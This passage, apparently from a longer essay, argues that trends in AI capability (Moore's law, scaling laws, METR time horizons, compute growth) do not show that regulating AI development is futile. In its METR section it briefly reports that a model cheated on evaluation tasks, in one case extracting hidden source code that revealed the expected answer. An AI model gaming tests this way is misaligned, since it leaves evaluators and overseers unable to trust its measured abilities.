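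Later data fit the curve but counted against the conclusion drawn from it. *Top Incomes in the Long Run of History* (2011), by Anthony Atkinson, Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez, used tax records from more than twenty countries over much of the twentieth century. Pareto's formula still described the top of the distribution well, but α had varied between roughly 1.5 and 3. If the formula applied to everybody, the richest 1% would receive about 22% of all income when α is 1.5 and less than 5% when it is 3. In the United States, their actual share of pre-tax income, excluding capital gains, fell from almost 20% in 1928 to about 8% in the early 1970s, then rose to about 18% by 2007.

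A curve can keep its form while the number that matters to people changes a great deal. For example, a trend in AI could remain exponential even if a law lengthened its doubling time.

The fall in inequality is weaker evidence about what laws can do. Two world wars, the Depression and inflation destroyed many large fortunes. Piketty argues that steep taxes did much to keep the rich from rebuilding them, but no country's history isolates the effect of taxes.

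Hirschman conceded that repeated use does not make an argument wrong, and that there might be laws of society that keep defeating reformers. He still found the repetition suspicious, and complained that critics tend to declare a policy futile at the first sign of trouble, before anyone has had time to learn and correct it. He also saw a similar argument on the political left, in theories such as Marx's, which hold that every society must pass through the same stages. The futility claim about AI resembles Marx's version, in which reformers cannot redirect a process of change, more than Pareto's, in which they cannot alter a structure that stays the same.

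### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, the research director of Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on the most economical chips had doubled about every year since 1959. He plotted five points, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, and extended the line to 65,000 components in 1975. In 1975, by then at Intel, he predicted that the doubling would slow to every two years by the end of the decade. Ilkka Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) points out that Moore had also changed what he was counting, from the chips with the cheapest components to the most complex chips on sale. The famous doubling time of 18 months was never his, although Intel's website attributed it to him in 2002.

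Moore did not treat the trend as a law in Popper's sense. In 1975 he broke it down into its causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and smaller components for about 32, together a factor of 640. He attributed the remaining factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness". He predicted a slowdown because he thought engineers had nearly exhausted the gains from this cleverness.

Tuomi argues that Moore's law "never was valid". The number of transistors on Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, then about every 33, and then about every 54 in the Pentium years. But Tuomi also reports that Intel's first processor had 2,250 transistors in 1971 and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. That is one doubling every 24 or 25 months, almost exactly Moore's revised figure of two years. Applying the two-year rule from 1971 gives about the right number for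 2000, but about two and a half times the actual number for 1997. The count recovered partly because manufacturers began to put memory on the same chip as the processor.

He also makes an arithmetical mistake that favours his case. He reports that desktop computers, adjusted for quality, became 41% cheaper each year from 1994 to 1999, and says that the price therefore halved every 24 months. A price that falls by 41% a year halves in about 16 months; 24 months is how long a quantity takes to double if it grows by 41% a year. In those years, the price of computing fell faster than the popular 18-month rule predicted, although it had fallen much more slowly before.

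Moore's law described several decades fairly well, but the reason it lasted matters more for AI. From the 1990s, chip companies published joint roadmaps with dates by which each new generation of manufacturing should be ready. Makers of chipmaking machines, chips and computers have to plan years ahead for one another, and the roadmaps gave them a common timetable. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines* (1996), described such trends as self-fulfilling prophecies, which persist partly because engineers and investors expect them to and spend accordingly. Chris Mack, an expert on chip manufacturing quoted in HughPickens.com's *Fifty Years of Moore's Law*, agrees that nothing about Moore's law was inevitable. Companies kept it going because they saw the benefits and feared falling behind.

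Tuomi rejects this explanation. He thinks that innovations outside the industry, such as the calculator, the personal computer and the web, repeatedly rescued chip makers by giving people new uses for chips. The economist Arnold Kling summarises him as saying that improvements in computing respond to demand and do not happen on their own. I see no conflict between the two explanations, because chip makers who share a timetable still need customers.

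The trend depended on money but was hard to stop, as the slump of 1984 and 1985 showed. Intel had developed a leading memory chip but would have had to spend $400 million on factories, with no obvious prospect of profit, so it gave up making such chips. Other manufacturers carried on, and memory chips continued to improve.

Keeping the trend going took more and more researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, 2020) estimated how many the industry employed by dividing its research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Chip density grew by about 35% a year throughout, but the number of researchers needed to sustain that pace doubled about every ten years, and by 2014 it was about 18 times what it had been in the early 1970s. At 2014 productivity, the number of researchers employed in 1971 would have increased density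 by only about 2% a year.

In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks considers the law to have ended after about fifty years. Growth in supercomputer speed, a related trend, may also have slowed, and Denning (2017) reports that the group that ranks the fastest machines attributed the possible slowdown to a weaker market for them.

### Kurzweil's longer curve

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on the future of technology, argues that computing power for a given price will keep growing exponentially or faster after Moore's law ends, because another technology takes over whenever one approaches its limits. He presents Moore's law as the fifth stage of this growth, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Kurzweil later defended exponential growth in a reply to Tuomi, who published a response.

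Kurzweil is right that growth remains exponential when the doubling time changes, but the change makes an enormous difference to the forecast. Over thirty years, doubling every 18 months multiplies the starting value by a million, while doubling every three years multiplies it by a thousand. Kling, who thinks the data may be closer to three years, makes this point about Kurzweil's long-range predictions.

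Critics also object that natural growth eventually levels off in an S-shaped curve. As Kurzweil says, a succession of technologies could avoid this if each new one arrives before growth from the last levels off. This has happened several times, but he admits that we cannot always predict which technology will come next, and past successions do not guarantee that the next one will arrive in time.

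Kurzweil's own mathematical model is the best reason not to use his law of accelerating returns against regulation. In the model, the growth of knowledge depends on how much computation people use, which depends on how much they spend on it. He gets his fastest growth by assuming that this spending rises exponentially. A government that reduced the spending would slow growth in the model without contradicting the law.

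### What scaling laws predict

Scaling laws are better candidates for laws, because they state what happens under given conditions. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), trained many models of different sizes and measured their loss, which is their error in predicting the next piece of a text. When they divided the compute sensibly between model size and data, they found approximately

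L = (C₀/C)⁰·⁰⁵

where L is the loss, C the compute and C₀ a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts what remains by another 11%. To halve the loss, a developer would need about a million times the compute.

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Ten times the compute called for a model about five times as large but less than twice the data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found this to be wrong in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and fitted a different formula:

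L = 1.69 + 406.4/N⁰·³⁴ + 410.7/D⁰·²⁸

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The first term is the loss that would remain however large the model and the data were. The researchers concluded that developers should increase N and D in about equal proportion, and tested this with a model called Chinchilla. It used about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. The formula gives a loss of about 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, and Chinchilla did better on most of the tests.

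The constant term also changes what extra compute is worth. If a developer took Chinchilla and used ten times the compute, divided equally between parameters and data, Hoffmann's formula predicts that the loss would fall by only about 4%. (A small fall in loss can still go with a large improvement in what a model can do.)

Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), then found that the formula published in the 2022 paper was a poor fit to data they had recovered from one of its charts. Their own estimates were 1.82 for the constant and about 0.35 and 0.37 for the two exponents. Besiroglu and two of his three co-authors, Erdil and Barnett, later wrote the Mechanize essay on the fixed order of technologies. Tomer Porian and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), traced the disagreement between Kaplan and Hoffmann to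 details such as how they had counted compute and adjusted the training procedure. These findings suggest that the formula is a useful engineering rule fitted to particular methods and data, which researchers will have to refit if they change the methods.

Specific abilities are harder to predict than loss. In its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI said that it had predicted the model's final loss from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and its success on part of a programming test from runs with at most a thousandth. It added that some abilities remained hard to predict. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed earlier results in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that performance on a task improved predictably in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the pattern.

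Later in 2025, Jakub Krajewski and colleagues had more success in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They predicted accuracy on several common tests directly from training compute, provided that the ratio of data to parameters stayed fixed. Their largest models had 17 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for frontier models. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Devvrit Khatri and colleagues studied reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. They found that performance follows an S-shaped curve as compute increases and plateaus at a level that depends on the method.

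A scaling law does not include time, so how fast loss falls depends on how fast developers add compute. If they use four times as much each year, loss falls by about 7% a year under Kaplan's formula. If regulation limited them to doubling their compute each year, loss would fall by about 3% a year. The formula would be equally accurate in both cases, but the capability trend would be about half as fast under regulation, apart from any gains from better methods.

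In Popper's terms, a scaling law is a conditional prediction. A forecast that some capability will arrive by 2028 also depends on developers continuing to spend. Politicians who speak of an inexorable flow of development take that spending for granted, although it is what a compute cap or a licence would affect.

### Incentives as the condition

A defender of the futility claim can accept all this and still have a good reply. Popper allowed that explained trends exist and persist as long as their conditions do. The defender can say that AI progress depends on the desire for profit and the rivalry between states, and that neither is about to disappear. On this view, the findings of Bloom and colleagues support the futility claim. When progress in chips became harder, companies hired 18 times as many researchers rather than accept slower progress. When Intel gave up memory chips, other companies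 took its place. A trend with that much money behind it may survive almost anything short of a catastrophe, even if it isn't a law.

This is the strongest version of the claim, and it explains Moore's law better than natural processes do. But the shocks that Moore's law survived were recessions, technical dead ends and the departure of individual companies, which left the reward for a better chip in place. No government tried to stop chips from becoming denser, and the American government helped pay for Sematech, a research consortium meant to keep the country's chip makers competitive. Fifty years of Moore's law are therefore weak evidence about what happens when regulation targets that reward.

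Regulation can make training large models less profitable. A company trains a large model because it expects the model to earn more than it costs, and a fine, a refused licence or a ban on selling the model lowers those expected earnings. A defender of the futility argument can answer that the prize is too large for any penalty to outweigh, but this is less plausible for a company that needs outside investors, owns data centres at known addresses and employs managers who could go to prison than for a government that fears for its survival.

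If MacKenzie is right that such trends depend partly on belief, people's expectations about regulation also affect them. A compute cap that investors expected to last would reduce spending on new data centres before it came into force. If they expected Congress to repeal it within a year, they might hardly cut spending.

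## How measured capability trends differ from assumed ones

Measurements leave little doubt that AI capability has grown fast, but they give much weaker support to each of three assumptions often used to argue that regulating its development is futile. People who make this argument often extend a smooth exponential curve of past capability to predict what will arrive whatever lawmakers do. This assumes that growth has been steady, that other measures of capability would show the same growth, and that the past rate will hold for the next few years.

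The best-known chart of AI capability trends comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, mention that the New York Times compared the chart to Moore's law, and they credit it with helping to build support for a slowdown, including from Yoshua Bengio and Senator Sanders. So people who want to slow AI down are often looking at the same chart as people who think nobody can.

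### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long its tasks take people. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt them, then takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. An AI model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

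METR next fits a curve to each model's results:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. If h is two hours and β is 0.6, the model succeeds on about 70% of half-hour tasks and 30% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is only 12 minutes.

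The gap between the two horizons is just as wide for real models. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, imply a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish much faster. A model with this horizon can't necessarily do whatever an employee does in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who lack an experienced employee's knowledge of the project. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with complete instructions and a clear test of success. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the researchers behind the measure wrote that many people overstate its precision and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully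 support.

### The doubling time has changed

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it published new estimates from a larger set of tasks. The doubling time was still about seven months (196 days) for data since 2019, but 131 days for data since 2023 and 89 days for data since 2024. Because the longer periods include the shorter ones, the contrast between the early and recent years must be greater than the difference between these figures.

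The 89-day figure is the least certain because it uses only data since 2024, which cover fewer models and less time. METR gave no range for it, but gave a range of 107 to 161 days for the data since 2023.

The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days on its old tasks to 131 days on its new ones, although the models were mostly the same. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

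A more basic problem is that METR's method assumes each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for AI, which need not be true. Under this assumption, if every model has the same β, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to the same gain in underlying ability, so a steady rise in ability appears as exponential growth in the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data without this assumption and estimated from the results how difficulty rises with human time. They found that it hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

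GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in early 2025. Frontier models thus crossed the easy stretch while the doubling time was shortening, which may explain some of the apparent acceleration. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth itself. They point out that METR estimates horizons without using release dates, so the method doesn't force the points onto a rising line.

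METR chose an exponential because it fits the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a definite date. It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. This is reasonable, but the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so growth could still level off later.

The doubling time has shortened so far, which fits the view that AI is unstoppable. But developers seem to have raised the growth rate considerably within a few years by changing how they train models. The rate evidently depends on what people do, which weakens the comparison with a natural process.

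### Where the measurements run out

Models have improved faster than METR can write tasks to test them. In its progress report for February 2026, METR described even its enlarged set of 228 tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already succeed on most of them. Only 31 of the tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, relying on estimates for the other 26.

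Because there are so few long tasks, small technical decisions have large effects. In March 2026 METR corrected a software mistake that had made its fitted curves slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length, so the correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

When METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as if the model had succeeded every time on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the assumed record was better than the real one. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which raised the original estimate. Excluding the 34 tasks that are publicly available online reduced the estimate from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of five research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model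 on them.

The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its own estimates within a factor of four. Its largest overestimates are probably for the tasks that appear longest. Correcting for this might lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

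These errors affect the estimate for a single model more than the trend over several years. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon rose from about 4 minutes to 12 hours, doubling about every 140 days. If the figure for Opus 4.6 were 7 hours instead, the doubling time would be about 155 days. METR's mistakes therefore give little support to the claim that capability has not grown quickly.

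The most recent points on the chart are less reliable. METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, and since May 2026 its website has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

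METR calculated the horizon in three ways. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, the choice of how to count cheating changes the estimate by about 20 months of progress.

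### Newer results from November 2026

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer than any in its old set, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) concluded that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

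The same update included work that requires judgement, and the models did worse on it. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have improved models' coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to decisions such as which line of research to pursue, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. A chart made mostly of checkable tasks may therefore exaggerate how fast AI is improving at other tasks.

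Two weeks earlier, METR had published a report on the pace of progress inside Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that progress on an index of benchmarks that Anthropic itself uses had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI in the research. It warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

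Outsiders can't check much of the evidence that AI development is accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic co-founder agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say exactly how much. The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, adds that someone who looked only at publicly released models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only with Anthropic's unreleased models, which the public cannot test.

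If the figure of 1.9 is about right, a forecast that extended Anthropic's earlier trend from October 2025 was far too low within a year. The error shows how quickly a trend that looked stable can change, though it gives no reason to expect a slowdown.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, measures progress without reference to human working time. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. It uses models' results to estimate both how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so a model that has taken only some of the tests can still get a score. Nguyen and Fithian regard the ECI as the main alternative to METR's measure, but note that its broader coverage makes the result harder to interpret. A reader unfamiliar with benchmarks can understand a time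 horizon of two hours but not an ECI score of 150.

The best scores on the ECI have risen in a nearly straight line that became steeper in April 2024. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the top score grew about 90% faster after that month than before, reaching about 15 points a year. The scale is arbitrary, so this does not mean that AI became useful 90% faster. But METR's data also show faster growth since 2024, and the ECI does not depend on how long tasks take people, so the acceleration is unlikely to be only a result of the easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found.

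The obvious explanation for the acceleration is the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer and which developers train largely through reinforcement learning. Epoch notes that the two roughly coincided. OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the bend. That gap is only weak evidence against the explanation, because few models ever set a new record, and with so few points near the bend, the best-fitting date can easily be several months off.

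It is harder to tell whether reasoning models gave capability a single boost or a lasting increase in its growth rate. After a single boost, growth should have fallen back to the old rate of about 8 points a year once every major developer had adopted the method. In September 2026, Epoch put growth since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, so there was no sign of that slowdown after two years. It could still come, because developers cannot keep expanding reinforcement learning much faster than their total compute. They could do so at first only because they started with very little of it.

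Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, likewise attributes part of the recent acceleration to reinforcement learning, which made progress easier for a given amount of research. He thinks AI's own contribution to research may explain more of it. Most of the benchmarks in the ECI, like METR's tasks, have answers that a program can check, so both measures favour what reinforcement learning improves most. No one knows how much of the acceleration would appear in a fair measure of all intellectual work.

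### Differences between kinds of work

METR has also found time horizons growing exponentially in domains outside software, but at very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A law aimed at one dangerous ability could therefore come years too early or too late if lawmakers relied on the software trend.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares forecasts of AI capability with data that OpenAI and Google have released about how their own staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam attributes this gap to benchmarks that leave out the messiness of real work, and says it is growing.

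Naam is right to prefer data on real work where they exist. But his comparison covers a few months at one company, and it isn't a controlled test because employees choose what to ask AI to do. As models improve, employees may give them harder and vaguer assignments, which would hold down the measured success rate even as the models got better. He also used little or no data from Anthropic, where METR reported the acceleration, because the company had not released comparable figures. His evidence supports the claim that METR's horizons don't apply to everyday research better than it supports an estimate of how fast AI is improving at that research.

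### From 16 hours to a working month

A forecast can show how much these disagreements matter. Suppose that the best model has a horizon of 16 hours, which is two working days, and that a working month is 167 hours. Getting from one to the other takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4 doublings. The three doubling times in METR's January table then give these results:

| Data since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
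|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 22 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 15 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 10 months |

The three forecasts differ by a year, even though they all come from one organisation, use one method and extend a regular exponential. The starting point is also uncertain. If the true horizon is 8 hours, the forecast needs another doubling, which adds three to six and a half months. A one-month horizon means that the model succeeds at month-long tasks only half the time. If its 80% horizon were still about a tenth as long, as it was for Opus 4.6, it would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about two days.

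A fairly strict law might delay these dates by about a year, which is also roughly how uncertain they are. A defender of the futility claim can fairly say that a year hardly matters, since the dates are all near and Congress may take longer than that to pass a bill. But this implies that the law's effect hardly matters either, which is a judgement about the value of time that the chart cannot settle.

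The uncertainty also makes it hard to tell whether a law is working. If a law lengthened the doubling time from 131 days to 196, the best model after a year would have a horizon of 58 hours instead of 110. METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, so even this large difference would be hard to detect. Opponents could wrongly cite the still-rising curve as proof that the law had failed, and supporters could wrongly credit the law if a new set of tasks happened to give lower scores.

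### Capability and adoption

A trend in what AI can do is also different from a trend in how much people use it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from the development of products and from their adoption. They expect adoption to take decades, because companies have to reorganise work and learn where they can trust the technology. Factories took about forty years to gain most of the benefit of replacing steam with electricity, since they had to rearrange the whole building around the new motors. In a survey they cite from August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its estimated share of working hours was between 0.5% and 3.5%.

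More recent figures on companies' use of AI also show slower growth than the capability charts do. The Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) draw on US Census Bureau surveys. In response to the same survey question, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, the share would take more than two years to double. A time horizon that doubled every 131 days would have grown to about three and a half times its original length in the same eight months.

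The comparison is limited because a share of firms cannot exceed 100%, and because the survey counts a company that uses AI once a week the same as one that has rebuilt its business around it. Still, someone who looked only at METR's chart would probably expect much faster adoption.

In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania observes that people who regard AI as a normal technology prefer market indicators. A critic had told him that METR's time horizons and the ECI imply very short timelines. (Mechanize, whose founders expect the automation of all work, sponsored the post.) The two sides are partly answering different questions. Market indicators are good evidence about how soon AI will change employment, which depends on millions of managers' decisions, but poor evidence about whether a model can help someone break into a computer network, which takes only one criminal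 using it.

Slow adoption gives governments more time to write rules on the use of AI in hiring or medicine, and those rules can affect how fast adoption happens. It helps less with regulating development, because that regulation has to take effect before a model exists or before others can copy it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect change to be gradual, also oppose policies meant to keep powerful AI in few hands, partly because they doubt governments could enforce them. So people can doubt such limits without believing that AI progress can't be stopped.

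### If progress is slowing

People who think AI is stalling can make the opposite mistake with the charts and conclude that rules on development are unnecessary. Short periods are especially bad evidence for a slowdown. Many commentators took OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 as a sign that progress was fading. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 138 minutes, against 94 for OpenAI's o3, released less than four months earlier. That amounts to one doubling every 204 days. On the revised tasks, the same two models scored 214 and 121 minutes, or one doubling every 137 days. The first rate resembles the old, slower trend, and the second resembles the faster one.

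Even if the slowdown were real, the need for a rule would still depend on how much harm the systems could do and how well other measures protect people from it. A model that can already help an attacker would still be unsafe if its successor were only slightly better. Slower progress would make some rules less urgent and give lawmakers more time to write them, but it might also make a delay easier to achieve, since competitors would catch up more slowly.

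Both the person who thinks progress is too fast to regulate and the person who thinks it is too slow to need regulating assume that the slope of a trend shows how it would respond to policy. A simple model shows why it doesn't. Let g be the number of times capability doubles in a year, and suppose that

g = a + bk

where k is the number of times training compute doubles in a year, b is how much each of those doublings contributes, and a is progress that would happen anyway. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, g is about 2.8. If k has been 2 throughout, the data fit a = 2.8 and b = 0 perfectly. They fit a = 0 and b = 1.4 just as well.

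If a law halved the growth of compute, k would fall to 1. In the first case, capability would still double 2.8 times a year, so the law would have no effect on the trend. In the second, capability would double only 1.4 times a year, and the horizon's doubling time would rise from 131 days to 262. Charts from before the law would look the same in both cases, whether the trend was fast or slow. To tell which case applies, a lawmaker needs evidence about how much of the progress comes from compute.

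## What would happen if compute grew more slowly

AI developers may run short of money for compute before any government limits it. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) concluded that if such a shortage made compute grow half as fast, time horizons would grow half as fast too. This implies that a is zero in the equation g = a + bk, where a is the progress that would happen anyway and b is what compute contributes. If they are right, a law that slowed the growth of compute would also slow the growth of capability.

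### How fast compute has grown

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At 4.5 times a year, it doubles about every five and a half months. The total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown more slowly, by about 3.3 times a year. If both rates continued, the largest training runs would use a growing share of the world's chips, so growth in training compute will probably have to slow at some point even without a law.

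The final training run takes only a small part of a developer's research compute. In 2024 it accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development (R&D). Nearly all the rest went on experiments, such as testing a new method on a small model before using it on a large one. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes that this breakdown comes from media reports, but Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies. The split matters for regulation because a compute cap applies to single training runs, and a developer's experiments may all be too small to reach it.

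### From compute to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues use four quantities. Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, E is the compute that goes into experiments, and A is algorithmic efficiency. A times C is therefore effective compute. They first assume that effective compute determines the time horizon:

Y = F(AC)

F can be almost any smooth function. Their second equation describes how fast methods improve:

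dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is how fast algorithmic efficiency rises, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent λ sets how much additional experimental compute speeds up progress. If it were 0.5, a developer would need four times the experimental compute to make progress twice as fast. The exponent β is greater than zero, which means that ideas get harder to find, so each further 1% improvement in methods takes more experiments than the last.

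The result follows in four steps:

1. The growth rate of Y equals γ times the sum of the growth rates of A and C, where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.
2. Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If the top of this fraction grows faster than the bottom, methods improve faster and the bottom catches up. If it grows more slowly, progress in methods slows until the two match. They match when A grows at λ/β times the rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues say that at current growth rates it takes only months to get close to this point.
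3. If developers keep training and experimental compute in a fixed proportion, both grow at the same rate as total R&D compute.
4. The growth rate of Y is therefore γ × (1 + λ/β) times the growth rate of R&D compute.

Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates up to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of time horizons.

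They estimate γ at about 0.45 and take a value of about 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI. With these numbers, ten times the training compute makes the time horizon nearly three times as long if methods stay the same. If experimental compute also rises tenfold, and researchers have had time to use it, the horizon becomes nearly eight times as long. About half of the effect of compute on growth comes through better methods. If this model is right, much of algorithmic progress is itself a result of compute, though people often treat the two as competing explanations of progress in AI.

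### The test on Llama and Qwen

Two exponential curves can rise together without one causing the other, so Whitfill and colleagues ran a separate test on two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer trained small and large models with the same methods, so A is constant and only compute varies. If the theory is right, plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of compute should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope.

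METR had not measured these models' time horizons in its usual way. The researchers estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. Across the 30 data points, a single shared slope accounted for 90.6% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark.

The lines flattened a little at the top, possibly because Meta trained every Llama model on the same amount of text, so the largest had too little data for their size. The researchers corrected for this with the Chinchilla formula, replacing each model's actual compute with the compute a well-balanced training run would have needed to reach the same loss. This raised the R² to 0.949.

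The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the researchers don't consider it decisive. They tested only two families, and a slightly bent curve fits better, with an R² of 0.972. The test also covers only the first equation. The paper includes no experiment showing that experimental compute drives better methods, though about half of its result depends on this.

### When the money runs short

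Whitfill and colleagues based their main projection on OpenAI's forecasts of its spending on compute, which The Information reported in September 2025. In these forecasts, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. The researchers assumed that growth would continue after 2030 at the rate forecast for the year before.

If compute grew more slowly, a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it would arrive seven years later than the past trend implies. The delay is longer because 80% reliability is harder to reach, so more of the progress toward it would happen after growth slows. For example, if the growth rate halved two years from now, a milestone that was three years away would be delayed by one year, and one that was six years away would be delayed by four.

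The delays are longer if the relation between compute and the horizon bends, so that each further gain takes more compute than the last. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability would then come seven years late instead of two.

The dates are already outdated because they are based on a seven-month doubling time. In METR's later figures, horizons double every three to four and a half months, which would bring a one-month horizon well before 2029 if nothing slowed down. The claimed ratio between the growth of compute and the growth of capability is still useful.

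### From a financial slowdown to a legal one

In the model, the reason compute grows more slowly makes no difference, so the same ratio should apply to a legal limit that affects the same compute. Halving the growth of compute means that developers who had quadrupled their compute each year would double it each year instead.

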